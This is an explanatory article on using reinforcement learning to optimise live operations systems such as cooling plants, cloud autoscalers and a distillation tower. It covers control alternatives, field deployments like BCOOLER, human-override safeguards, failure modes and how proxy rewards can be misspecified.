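# Reinforcement learning for continuous optimisation of operations systems: safety constraints and failure modes

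## What reinforcement learning does in a live system, and when it is chosen

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. It became known through board games and video games. Engineers have since used it to adjust live systems such as cooling plants, cloud services, warehouse stocks, generators and chemical processes. They usually want to save some energy or money without making the service worse. A common worry is that the program will sometimes take harmful actions as it learns.

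### The loop

Suppose an RL program runs a chiller plant, which makes the cold water that air-conditions a large building. Every five minutes the program reads sensors for water temperatures, the weather and the building's cooling load, then sends out a few setpoints, which are target values such as a supply-water temperature of 7 °C. Ordinary low-level controllers adjust the valves and pumps to reach those targets. At the end of the five minutes the program receives its reward, which could be the negative of the electricity used in that interval.

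An autoscaler, the program that decides how many servers a cloud service rents, follows the same loop. It observes the request rate and response times, then adds or removes servers. Its reward falls with every server rented and with every request that misses the service-level objective (SLO), a performance target such as 99% of requests answered within 100 ms.

Both are instances of a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is only roughly true in a real plant, because sensors don't measure everything that affects the next state, such as scale building up inside a pipe.

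The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the program observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network, or a search over a learned model. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, a kilowatt-hour saved eight hours from now counts about 38% as much as one saved now. The *value function* $Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s, a]$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$.

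The value function is what lets the policy give up something now for something later. An autoscaler that drops ten servers at 8:55 looks thrifty for five minutes. If traffic climbs at nine and new servers take a while to start, it then loses far more in missed requests, and a well-trained $Q$ already includes that loss at 8:55. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, gets there by correcting its estimate after every step:

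$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the new estimate from the latest step, and $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses the same idea but replaces the table of values with a neural network.

"Continuous" here refers to time. The policy acts every few minutes for as long as the plant runs, and in many installations engineers keep retraining it on data that its own actions produced. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) presents this cycle as a short algorithm. Engineers train a policy $\pi_0$ on logs from the rules or classical controller that ran the system before. They run $\pi_0$ for a while, train $\pi_1$ on the new logs, and repeat. *A Survey of Reinforcement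 Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports very different retraining intervals. Facebook's Horizon platform retrained its policy for sending notifications every day, while Alibaba retrains its policy for restocking warehouses about every six weeks.

Retraining a policy on data it generated can improve it or make it worse. Facebook's notification policy at first performed as well as the system it replaced, then outperformed it as the policy's own data replaced the old logs. But if the network drops a command and the log records it as carried out, the controller's next round of training teaches it the effect of an action that never happened. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran an RL controller in an occupied house. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, they recommend reading each setpoint back from the thermostat before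 using the data for training.

### What else the operator could use

Fixed rules are the easiest alternative to set up. One such rule might switch off a generator when the load stays below a threshold for ten minutes. People who know the equipment can write the rules from experience alone, and anyone can read them afterwards. They may be enough for a plant whose demands hardly vary, but they do badly when conditions differ from what their writers expected.

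A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller holds one measured quantity at its setpoint. It takes the error $e(t)$, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and computes its output as

$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

so it responds to the present error, to the error accumulated so far, and to how fast the error is changing. It needs three well-chosen gains and no model of the plant. In a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, describe PID as cheap and well codified. It struggles, they find, where the plant is nonlinear, drifts over time, switches between modes or responds slowly, and where several loops disturb one another. Nor does a PID loop decide what its setpoint ought to be.

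Phaidra, a company that supplies RL controllers for data-centre cooling, promotes them as a remedy for the slow response of PID loops. In a liquid-cooled AI data centre, thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds, but a PID loop responds only after the coolant warms up, a lag of three to five minutes (Phaidra, 2026). The company's agent instead monitors the electrical power going into the racks and changes the setpoints before the heat fully registers in the coolant. Phaidra reports 75 to 80% less temperature overshoot than with well-tuned PID. However, the agent has a power reading that the PID loop lacks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the learned policy alone. Control engineers have long added such early signals to PID loops, a technique called feed-forward, and a comparison with a PID loop that has the same power reading would be a fairer test of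 what the learning adds.

At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of actions over, say, the next 24 hours, within explicit limits. It carries out the first action, then plans again from new measurements. MPC is the better choice where such a model exists or where hard limits matter most. Building the model takes engineering time, and RL may save some of it.

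Mulayim's team tested that promise in one Indiana house. Each method adjusted the heat pump's thermostat for a month, and the team compared both with a constant setpoint.

| | Constant setpoint | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
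| Predicted share of people dissatisfied with the temperature | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Estimated engineer-days for another house | – | 9 | 6 |

RL's lead in the top row comes from letting the house get colder, and the occupants filed three discomfort reports during the RL month. After adjusting for the lower temperature, MPC is ahead, but the gap between the two methods is not statistically significant in either row. The test also covered only one house, with the two months in different winters, so the savings are best read as a draw. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that RL saves about three engineer-days, all in fitting and tuning, but that a single engineer-day costs more than $1,000, or several years of energy savings in a typical home. By those estimates, neither method pays for itself in one house. A large plant can spread the same labour cost over a much bigger energy bill.

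The two methods also overlap. The RL controller in this test learned a simple thermal model of the house and planned with it, much as MPC does. The main difference was that the RL controller updated its model every day from new data, while the MPC controller kept the model that engineers had fitted beforehand.

Field evidence is scarce. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on the two methods in buildings and describes field demonstrations as rare. Before the Indiana test, all the peer-reviewed RL trials in homes that Mulayim's team could find added up to 43 days.

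Bayesian optimisation suits a different task, finding good values for a few settings when each trial is slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome of each untried combination of settings and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries a combination with a good predicted result or high uncertainty. It needs no logs or advance training. On a routine tuning task at a real particle accelerator, *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues, 2023) compared it with an optimiser trained beforehand with RL. The RL-trained optimiser generally did better, but it was not always the best choice. Training is probably worthwhile for an operator who tunes the same machine every week, but Bayesian optimisation is more sensible for a one-off job.

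A bandit algorithm also learns by trial and error, but it estimates only the immediate reward of each action, sometimes using context, and ignores how the action affects later states. It is simpler than RL and needs less data, and it suffices where actions have no lasting effect. Choosing which of two lightly loaded data centres should answer a request is close to that case. Cooling a building has lasting effects because water and concrete hold heat for hours.

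Rawat describes a check in Horizon for whether a problem needs reinforcement learning. Before any policy training, a tool uses the logs to fit a model that predicts next states and rewards. If nothing in the state helps to predict the next state, the problem is not sequential and an ordinary supervised predictor is enough. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward, the problem is a bandit. Notifications justified reinforcement learning because much of the value of sending one comes long after the decision.

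Reinforcement learning is worth considering when present actions change later states, rewards come late, and the system's behaviour is hard to model. The last condition often gets too little weight, and operators who know a lot about their plant have good reason to use that knowledge. Rawat simulated a market with 500 successive production decisions and measured how far each method fell short of the best possible policy. A method that knew the form of the demand equation and the producer's costs, and had only two coefficients to estimate, fell short by four to six units. Tabular Q-learning, which started without that knowledge, fell short by between 840 and 990 units.

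### What operators hand over in practice

Companies that run RL in production seldom let it control the whole system. In the deployments Rawat surveys, RL handles one narrow component and the surrounding controller stays in place. At YouTube, an RL policy selects candidate videos and a separate model ranks them. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, RL estimates the long-run value of having a driver in a given area, and an existing matching method uses those estimates to assign orders. Meta used RL to tune a couple of dozen parameters in its formula for advertising bids, then deployed the retuned formula without the neural networks used in training.

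Rawat puts the typical gain at one or two percent over incumbent systems that firms had already tuned well. Some cases in the survey gained much more. A Chinese hotel chain raised revenue per available room by 11.8% in a five-hotel pilot, and BCOOLER, a controller for cooling plants in commercial buildings, cut energy use by 9% and 13% at two sites. Companies have more reason to publish the deployments that worked, so the typical gain across everything they tried is presumably lower.

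In the successful cases, decisions recur at high volume, and dense logs record each action and the probability with which it was chosen. Mistakes are bounded and reversible, and an experiment can measure the result. Rawat's warning signs are mostly the opposite: rare decisions, logs without those probabilities, a possible catastrophe with no safeguard, or a classical optimiser that already captures most of the value. Few organisations meet all the conditions, and almost every confirmed deployment in the survey comes from a handful of very large technology firms.

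In buildings, choosing which component RL handles means choosing the control layer at which it acts. RL can tune the gains of an existing PID loop, replace the loop, work in combination with MPC, or choose the setpoints and schedules that lower-level loops follow. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that the pipes, coils and fans stay the same in all four arrangements. The arrangements differ in how much authority the policy has over the equipment and how much modelling, commissioning and handling of limits they require.

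An operator can also let the policy advise without giving it authority to act. Patterson-UTI, a drilling contractor, does this with the generators on its land rigs. Running too many generators wastes fuel and wears them out, and running too few can interrupt drilling. The company's earlier rules recommended shutting down a generator once the load had dropped, sometimes just before it rose again, so crews had to wait for power and many switched the automation off. Whitfield (2026), in *Novel machine learning agent adds predictive capability to automated generator controls*, describes the replacement, a DQN that learned from two months of logs from each of 104 rigs. It can propose adding a generator, removing one or making no change, and the driller accepts or dismisses the proposal in a pop-up.

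Patterson-UTI tried it on nine rigs in 2023 and 2024, chosen because their loads varied a lot. By the company's figures, shutdowns fell by a median of 2.3 a day and ignored advisories by 5.9 a day, while the average number of generators online rose by only 0.04. The drop in shutdowns with almost the same number of generators online is decent evidence of better timing. The drop in ignored advisories is weaker evidence, because the new system also issued fewer alerts, which left fewer to ignore. The company has not yet quantified the long-term effect on fuel. Someone still has to decide, when setting the reward, how much fuel is worth burning to avoid a power shortage, although the company's lead data scientist presents the change as a move away from experts who tune thresholds.

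ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, went further and let RL directly control valves on a distillation tower at its Yokkaichi plant. The tower purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS and Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the algorithm, said in a joint announcement that existing PID and advanced process control could not handle the task (Yokogawa, 2023). The manager in charge later explained that the team had deliberately looked for such a case and did not want to replace conventional loops that worked well.

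Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article produced with Yokogawa's support, describes how engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained a policy in it, and went back to training whenever they could not explain the policy's behaviour. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the policy controlled the valves itself, at first for 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. It has now run for more than four years. Rule-based limits constrained its commands, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off at any time.

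The two companies report 40% reductions in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions. Yokogawa defines the baseline in a note as the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level in this column under manual control. The figure therefore compares RL with manual control for one task on one column, and is not evidence that RL beats a good predictive controller. According to the same statement, the model stayed in use unaltered after the company modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, so "continuous" here means continuous operation, not constant retraining.

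### How such a controller fails

The early statement of why all this is hard is the list of nine challenges that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues drew up in 2019, when two of the three worked at DeepMind and one at Google Brain:

- learning from fixed logs of another controller
- learning on the real system from few samples
- large and continuous sets of states and actions
- safety limits, which they express through a constrained version of the MDP
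- systems that are only partly observable or that change over time
- rewards that are vague or pull in several directions
- operators who want explanations
- computing each action in time
- delays in sensors, actuators or rewards

A follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), added most of these challenges to simulated balancing and walking tasks. Two of the strongest algorithms of the time failed quickly when several challenges were combined, even in mild form.

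Three failures cause most of the harm a live controller can do. One is *unsafe exploration*, which is harm done while the controller learns by trying actions whose effects are uncertain. On a live system, every such trial is also a real decision. When Meta gathered data for its bidding policy, it added random noise of about 5% to the bids. Rawat reports that this was near the most the company would accept, because it already reduced performance by about half a percent on the affected traffic, and that a poorly trained policy could have lost millions of dollars within hours.

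*Reward misspecification* is a gap between what the operator wants and the proxy reward, the measurable quantity that the policy maximises instead. A policy can then earn a high reward while giving the operator a poor result. In the Indiana house, the proxy for comfort was the difference between the indoor temperature and the temperature the occupants had asked for. Two of their three complaints came when the house was at 18 °C, exactly the temperature they had set for that hour.

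*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which the policy trained and those in which it acts. A pump loses efficiency or a customer's traffic changes, and estimates from last year become wrong. The policy can also cause the shift by steering the system into states that the incumbent never visited. In Rawat's pricing simulation, the best of six candidate policies spent 75% of its time in a range of market conditions that made up 1% of the log. One standard method for estimating a policy's value from such a log ranked the six no better than chance.

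## One controller from specification to live test: cooling two commercial sites

DeepMind and Google built BCOOLER, an RL controller for cooling systems, with Trane, a company that supplies building management systems. Few RL controllers are as fully documented in public. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the limits the team specified, the faults they found and the rules for switching the controller off.

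### The predecessor in Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the system. The operators had to carry out each recommendation by hand and told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision.

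*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the successor, which sent its commands directly to the plant. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. Of the combinations that met its safety constraints, the controller picked the one with the lowest predicted use.

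Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The controller discarded low-confidence actions. Its software checked the chosen action against the operators' list of limits, and the on-site control system then checked it against its own limits. Other software continuously monitored for violations and, if it found one, moved the plant smoothly to a neutral state. The cloud service and the plant communicated constantly, the old rules remained available as a backup, and an operator could take over at any time. Google also confined the controller to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings.

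At launch the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before, and about 30% less after nine months. Gamble and Gao credit the growing amount of training data. But the baseline is the plants' own past performance, so milder weather or other improvements in the same months could account for part of the gain.

Rawat does not count this system as confirmed RL, citing the lack of a public primary source that rules out predictive control. Luo and colleagues come close to providing one, since they describe BCOOLER's core RL algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Like the controller in the Indiana house, this one is hard to distinguish from MPC, because both learn to predict what an action will do and then search for a good one.

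### Writing down the problem

A water-cooled chiller plant has two water loops. One carries cold water to the building and brings it back warm. The chillers move heat from that loop into the second, the condenser loop, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors by evaporation. Colder condenser water reduces the work the chillers must do but increases the work of the towers, and the best balance depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs.

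The existing controller at both sites was a *Sequence of Operations*, a rule-based program that decides which machines run and what setpoints they follow. BCOOLER replaced the program's setpoints with its own, but the low-level controllers that track setpoints did not change.

| Part of the problem | What BCOOLER used |
|---|---|
| Time step | 5 minutes |
| Observations | 50 sensor readings, out of 176 available |
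| Actions | 12 settings |
| Reward | Negative of the chiller plant's energy use in the step |
| Action constraints | 59 |
| State constraints | 24 |

At one site, the 12 settings included a water temperature for each of three chillers, between 40 and 52 °F, and a target temperature for the cooling towers. Others controlled the flow of condenser water and the number of chillers, towers and pumps in use. Two applied only to "free cooling", in which cold outdoor air provides the cooling and the compressors stay off.

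The 59 action constraints limit the controller's commands. A simple one might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42 °F. Software can check such a rule before sending a command, so the team required these constraints to hold every time.

The 24 state constraints limit sensor readings after an action. For example, the supply water might have to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C) over the next 15 minutes. Nobody can guarantee that in advance, because the weather and the building's load also affect the temperature. The team considered turning these limits into penalties in the reward, but found it very hard to get anyone to put a value on a violation, so they kept the limits and tolerated a small amount of violation.

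Some limits were hard to write down. One capped a temperature at a value that depended on six other quantities, some of them sensor readings and others settings the facility manager can change. The cap appears to vary linearly between two values as another quantity changes, with three degrees of slack added and an overall maximum. Facility managers can look at a plant and tell whether something is wrong, but before this project nobody had asked them to list every possible wrong situation in advance, in a form a program could use.

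### One decision, step by step

BCOOLER chooses an action by searching over many possible actions, using ten networks to predict their consequences. Luo and colleagues chose this design over a network that outputs actions directly, partly because such a network would have needed careful tuning to satisfy so many interacting limits.

Each of the ten networks takes the 50 readings and 12 candidate settings and predicts 25 numbers. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest reading of each constrained sensor in the same period, or the lowest where the limit is a minimum. The networks learn to predict these numbers from logs of past operation. They share one architecture, but each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order, so their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. The team retrained them every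 day.

Fifteen minutes is three steps, so this controller's value function covered very few of the distant consequences that RL can take into account, which is the usual argument for using it.

Every five minutes the controller went through four stages:

1. It generated candidates by changing the current settings, mostly by small amounts and sometimes by large ones. It applied the action constraints to each setting in turn before moving on to the next. Without those constraints even a coarse grid holds about 10 million combinations, and with them about 100,000 remained. If more were left, random sampling cut them to 100,000.
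2. The ten networks evaluated each candidate. For every predicted quantity the controller computed the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten answers.
3. It discarded each candidate that failed $\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c \le u$ for any constrained quantity $c$ with limit $u$. The team set $\alpha$ to 1.
4. In 95% of cases it took the surviving candidate with the highest value of $-\mu_E - \alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ is energy use. In the other 5% it explored, drawing a survivor at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta(-\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E)}$, where $\beta$ was 0.01.

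Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45 °F. If the ten networks predict 44.6 °F on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F, the mean plus the standard deviation is 45.1 °F, so the controller discards the candidate even though the average prediction is within the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.3 °F, the sum is 44.9 °F and the controller keeps the candidate.

Suppose two candidates survive. The networks predict 400 kW for A with a deviation of 5, and 398 kW for B with a deviation of 20. In normal operation the controller penalises uncertainty, so A scores −405, B scores −418, and the controller chooses A. On an exploratory step it rewards uncertainty, so A scores −395 and B scores −378. B is then more likely to be chosen, but only by a factor of $e^{0.17}$, or about 1.2. If the scores are in kilowatts, as in this invented example, exploration is close to a uniform draw from the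 surviving candidates.

A full day has 288 steps, so about 14 are exploratory. The exploratory actions pass through the same filter as the rest. If the predictions are right, exploration uses some extra energy but doesn't break a limit.

Luo and colleagues claim only that the state constraints hold if the prediction model is correct. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much the ten networks' predictions differ, not how wrong they are. Networks that learned from the same narrow log can make similar predictions that are all wrong, and a faulty sensor gives all of them bad data at once. Even if $\sigma$ measured error accurately and errors were normally distributed, a candidate that only just passes with a margin of one standard deviation would still exceed the limit about 16% of the time.

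### Models that ignored the actions

The team started with less than a year of logs from the Sequence of Operations, whose rules are deterministic. Many of the logged settings never changed, so the early networks could predict energy use well from the state of the plant alone. When engineers changed an action in the input, the prediction often stayed the same. Such a model is useless for control because it gives every candidate action the same score. Average prediction error did not reveal this problem because the predictions were accurate on the logged data.

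The engineers found the fault by testing sensitivity. They first drew on HVAC experts and careful analysis of the logs to collect a few dozen relationships describing how energy use should respond to a change in one setting. For example, running two chillers uses more power than running one when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW of heat), but less power at 800 tons.

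Each relationship then became a *unit test*, a term from software engineering for a small automatic check of one behaviour. A test took a real moment from the data, changed one action and held everything else fixed. It might move a chiller's setpoint from 42 °F by half a degree up or down, then compare the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. When the tests became too numerous to inspect by eye, the engineers combined them into one score:

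$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\frac{|\text{pred}_{d,r} - \text{actual}_{d,r}|}{\text{norm}_r}\right]\right]$$

Here $r$ runs over the relationships and $d$ over the data points. "Actual" is the expected change, and the divisor puts different relationships on a common scale. A lower score is better, and the score became the main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

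The engineers lowered the score by making two changes. They limited each prediction's inputs to the actions that directly affect it and a few important sensor readings, and they split the network into separate parts so that each group of predictions had its own inputs. They accepted that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affects energy use, even though those pumps draw a lot of power. The team then trained only on data from the days when BCOOLER was in control and discarded the Sequence of Operations log, which was about ten times larger. They suspected that the settings chosen by the fixed rules were too strongly correlated for a network to tell their effects apart.

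The sensitivity test is probably the easiest part of the paper to reuse elsewhere, since it needs no simulator and no time on the live plant. But its expected answers come from experts and existing data, so it covers only relationships that people already know about, one action at a time. A model can pass every test and still be wrong about an unusual combination of settings, and a search for the lowest predicted energy among 100,000 candidates is quite likely to pick such a combination.

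### Limits that conflicted or were too tight

On some steps the controller produced no action. The engineers found that some constraints contradicted one another, so no candidate action passed the filter. Each limit had seemed reasonable when somebody proposed it. The engineers worked through the conflicts with Trane and the facility managers, asking which limits the plant needed.

Limits that are too tight are harder to notice than an empty set of allowed actions, because the controller keeps running but performs badly. The team found several such limits by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the Sequence of Operations. The old program had taken actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. Trane agreed to relax those limits.

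Some of the state constraints were so tight that the incumbent broke them too. Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER met the constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the incumbent's. This is reassuring if the incumbent was already running the building acceptably, but it shows only parity, measured partly against limits that the engineers themselves came to regard as wrong.

### Sensors and equipment that changed

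Every chiller has a sensor for the temperature of the water leaving it, and another sensor sits in the common pipe that all the chillers feed. With only one chiller running, its sensor and the one in the common pipe should read about the same. Over time the readings drifted apart, and they jumped after someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors.

BCOOLER learned to allow for the difference. In one case a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the common pipe, where the upper limit was 45 °F. A setpoint of 45 would have produced a reading of 43 in the pipe, so BCOOLER used 47 and got 45. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement that the controller discovered, and it did improve energy use. But the water was really at 45 °F only if the pipe's sensor was right. And once a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47 can put the pipe over its limit until new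 data correct the model.

Scale and dirt also reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. During the live tests, engineers several times modified the software that converted BCOOLER's commands into signals for the equipment. The data also had ordinary faults, such as missing values, sensors stuck on one reading, and units that didn't match the constants in the constraints. Automatic checks caught many of these, but people found others only when they watched the controller closely or asked why it had lost control of the plant. The team made a checklist from the faults at the first site, so the second site was much quicker to prepare.

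### Actions with slow effects

A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes. Switching a chiller affects the system for longer, because one constraint forbade turning a chiller on and off more than once in two hours. Before switching one off, a controller has to predict whether the remaining chillers can meet the cooling demand for that long, which a model with a 15-minute horizon can't do. The order in which the chillers run matters over weeks, since operators want to spread the wear.

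The team did not change the order of the chillers. They wrote rules, based on expert knowledge and past data, to decide how many chillers to run, which was one of the plant's biggest decisions. The learned model then set everything else given that number, so the final version of BCOOLER was partly a new rule-based controller.

In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) also tried to learn this decision. Most of them were at DeepMind, and several had worked on BCOOLER. They used a simulator that Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues had checked against data from a large real cooling system (*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In the task, one of two chillers should be running at any time, and part of the reward was for sharing the work equally between them.

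A standard RL agent learned to collect the sharing reward early by switching chillers on and off every five minutes. It got a higher total reward than any other method, but this switching would damage real machines. Wong's team had tried penalising frequent switching, but agents trained with that penalty learned nothing useful.

Their alternative used two agents. One turned the chillers on and off and decided how long to wait before switching again, from five minutes to four hours. The other adjusted temperatures in between. The pair kept each chiller on for hours at a time and used 10% less energy than the standard agent. It also used 17% less than a rule-based controller, but the researchers wrote that controller themselves, with one fixed setpoint, so it is a weaker baseline than Trane's. The team had not tried the method in a real building.

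### Handing control back

The Sequence of Operations controlled the plant at both commercial sites by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations at any time, but they took effect only after an operator flipped a switch.

Control automatically went back to the old program if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it failed to produce an action because of a bug or conflicting constraints. DeepMind's team and Trane could also each switch BCOOLER off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to switch it back on. The building management system ran its own safety checks on every command and could alter a command before passing it on.

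The first automatic rule acts only after a violation. That is acceptable when the water is a degree too warm, because the old program can cool it again before many people notice. The rule would be a poor safeguard for equipment that a single bad command can destroy.

### The live test

The first site was a university, where the plant cooled several buildings. The second was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site the team ran BCOOLER and the Sequence of Operations on alternate days for three months, in a season of changing temperatures. They dropped the two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not count toward the other's result. They grouped the remaining hours into brackets by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each bracket, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each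 bracket.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the Sequence of Operations at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use complex, based on the order in which the paper introduces them. Engineers had tuned the Sequence of Operations while preparing the sites, so the saving over an untuned plant would probably be larger.

The gains were biggest in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the machines run near full capacity, so the controller has few options. Part of the saving came from colder condenser water. The old program kept the condenser water setpoint fixed, while BCOOLER lowered it when that saved more energy in the chillers than it added in the towers. An engineer who knows this could write a better rule, but it is an open question how much of the 9% or 13% saving that rule would capture.

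This test was careful by the standards of the field. Khabbazi and colleagues judge that 71% of the papers in their review used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. They trust a test that compares the controller with measurements from the same building, covers all or most of that building, and lasts at least a week. The tests in commercial buildings that met these criteria showed average energy savings of 15%, weighted by duration. BCOOLER's figures are a little below that average, which makes them easier to believe, although the tests don't all measure the same equipment. Only 9% of the papers gave a confidence interval for their savings, and Luo and colleagues give none for theirs.

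Two possible biases remain. Khabbazi and colleagues warn that a controller can save energy by letting a building's walls and floors drift from their usual temperature, so that the next controller has to use extra energy to bring them back. They estimate that such effects can last for several days. If BCOOLER let the buildings get slightly warmer, the incumbent started every other morning with that extra heat, and dropping two hours of data may not have removed the whole effect. The reward also counted only the chiller plant's energy. Warmer supply water can force the building's fans to move more air, and the extra fan energy could offset part of the plant's saving. Nothing in the paper shows that either happened, and the comfort limits would have kept both effects small.

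The savings also grew during the test. Luo and colleagues offer three explanations: more data, software fixes during the test, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. They can't separate the effects of these, or of the individual parts of the design. To measure the uncertainty margin's contribution, they would have had to run BCOOLER with and without it across a range of weather, while the sensors and equipment kept changing, and three months was too short for that. The test is evidence for the whole combination, including the hand-written chiller rules, the repeated revision of the limits and the close attention of a large team, but it gives no estimate of what any one safeguard prevented.

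That attention is also the main obstacle to wider use. Luo and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf RL algorithm would have worked and that the method cannot be widely adopted until each new site needs far less engineering.

### What came afterwards

By mid-2022 DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting cooling in Google's data centres, and Google had begun offering a similar service to its cloud customers, according to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022). Jim Gao, a co-author of both the 2016 and 2018 announcements, had left by then. Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise* names him as one of the three people who founded the company in 2019.

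In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced a model predictive control (MPC) system that makes its forecasts with neural ordinary differential equations, networks that learn how fast each quantity in a building changes. The company reports savings of up to 19% in early testing. Luo and colleagues had argued for RL partly because MPC needs a detailed physical model of every building, and a learned forecast removes much of that objection. In March 2026, Rawat still described the evidence for BCOOLER as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

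## Choosing the reward, and what happens when it is wrong

BCOOLER's reward had a single term, the chiller plant's energy use, and the facility managers' other concerns went into 83 constraints. Many RL controllers instead combine several aims in one number. In an example from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, a robot's operators may want it to do its task well, work fast, use little energy and wear out slowly. Whoever writes the reward has to decide how much extra wear to accept for faster work, and training then applies that trade-off in every situation, including ones the writer never thought about.

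### Why operators optimise a proxy

Operators often can't measure what they want, or can't measure it soon enough to train on. A cloud provider wants customers to renew their contracts, but renewals come once a year and depend on many other things, so it rewards its autoscaler for low response times instead. A building owner wants tenants to be comfortable, but uses temperature readings as a substitute.

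Such a proxy usually works well in ordinary operation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers imagine typical behaviour and pick a quantity that tracks their aim under that behaviour. On a normal motorway, for instance, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But training searches for whatever behaviour scores best, which may be something nobody imagined.

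A proxy reward can have the wrong weights, omit a term, depend on a measurement that the policy can influence, or cover too short a time horizon. One reward can have several of these faults.

### Wrong weights

*FIRM* (2020) describes an RL controller for microservices, the small separate programs that make up a large cloud application. It sets limits on each program's processor time, memory bandwidth and other resources. Qiu, Mao and colleagues, in *AWARE*, a framework for running such controllers on production clouds, reuse its design and write the reward as

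$$r = \alpha \cdot SP \cdot |R| + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i \in R} RU_i$$

$SP$ is the latency target divided by the measured latency, capped at 1 when the service meets the target. $RU_i$ is the utilisation of resource $i$, between 0 and 1, and $|R|$ is the number of resources. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between fast answers and full use of the hardware.

Take two resources, a target of 100 ms and $\alpha = 0.5$, and compare two ways of running the service:

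| | Latency | SP | Utilisation of each resource | Latency term | Utilisation term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the target | 100 ms | 1.0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Misses the target | 125 ms | 0.8 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.55 |

A policy trained on this reward will prefer to miss the target. In general, missing pays whenever

$$(1-\alpha)\,\Delta RU > \alpha\,(1 - SP)$$

where $\Delta RU$ is the average gain in utilisation. Here the preference reverses once $\alpha$ exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56.

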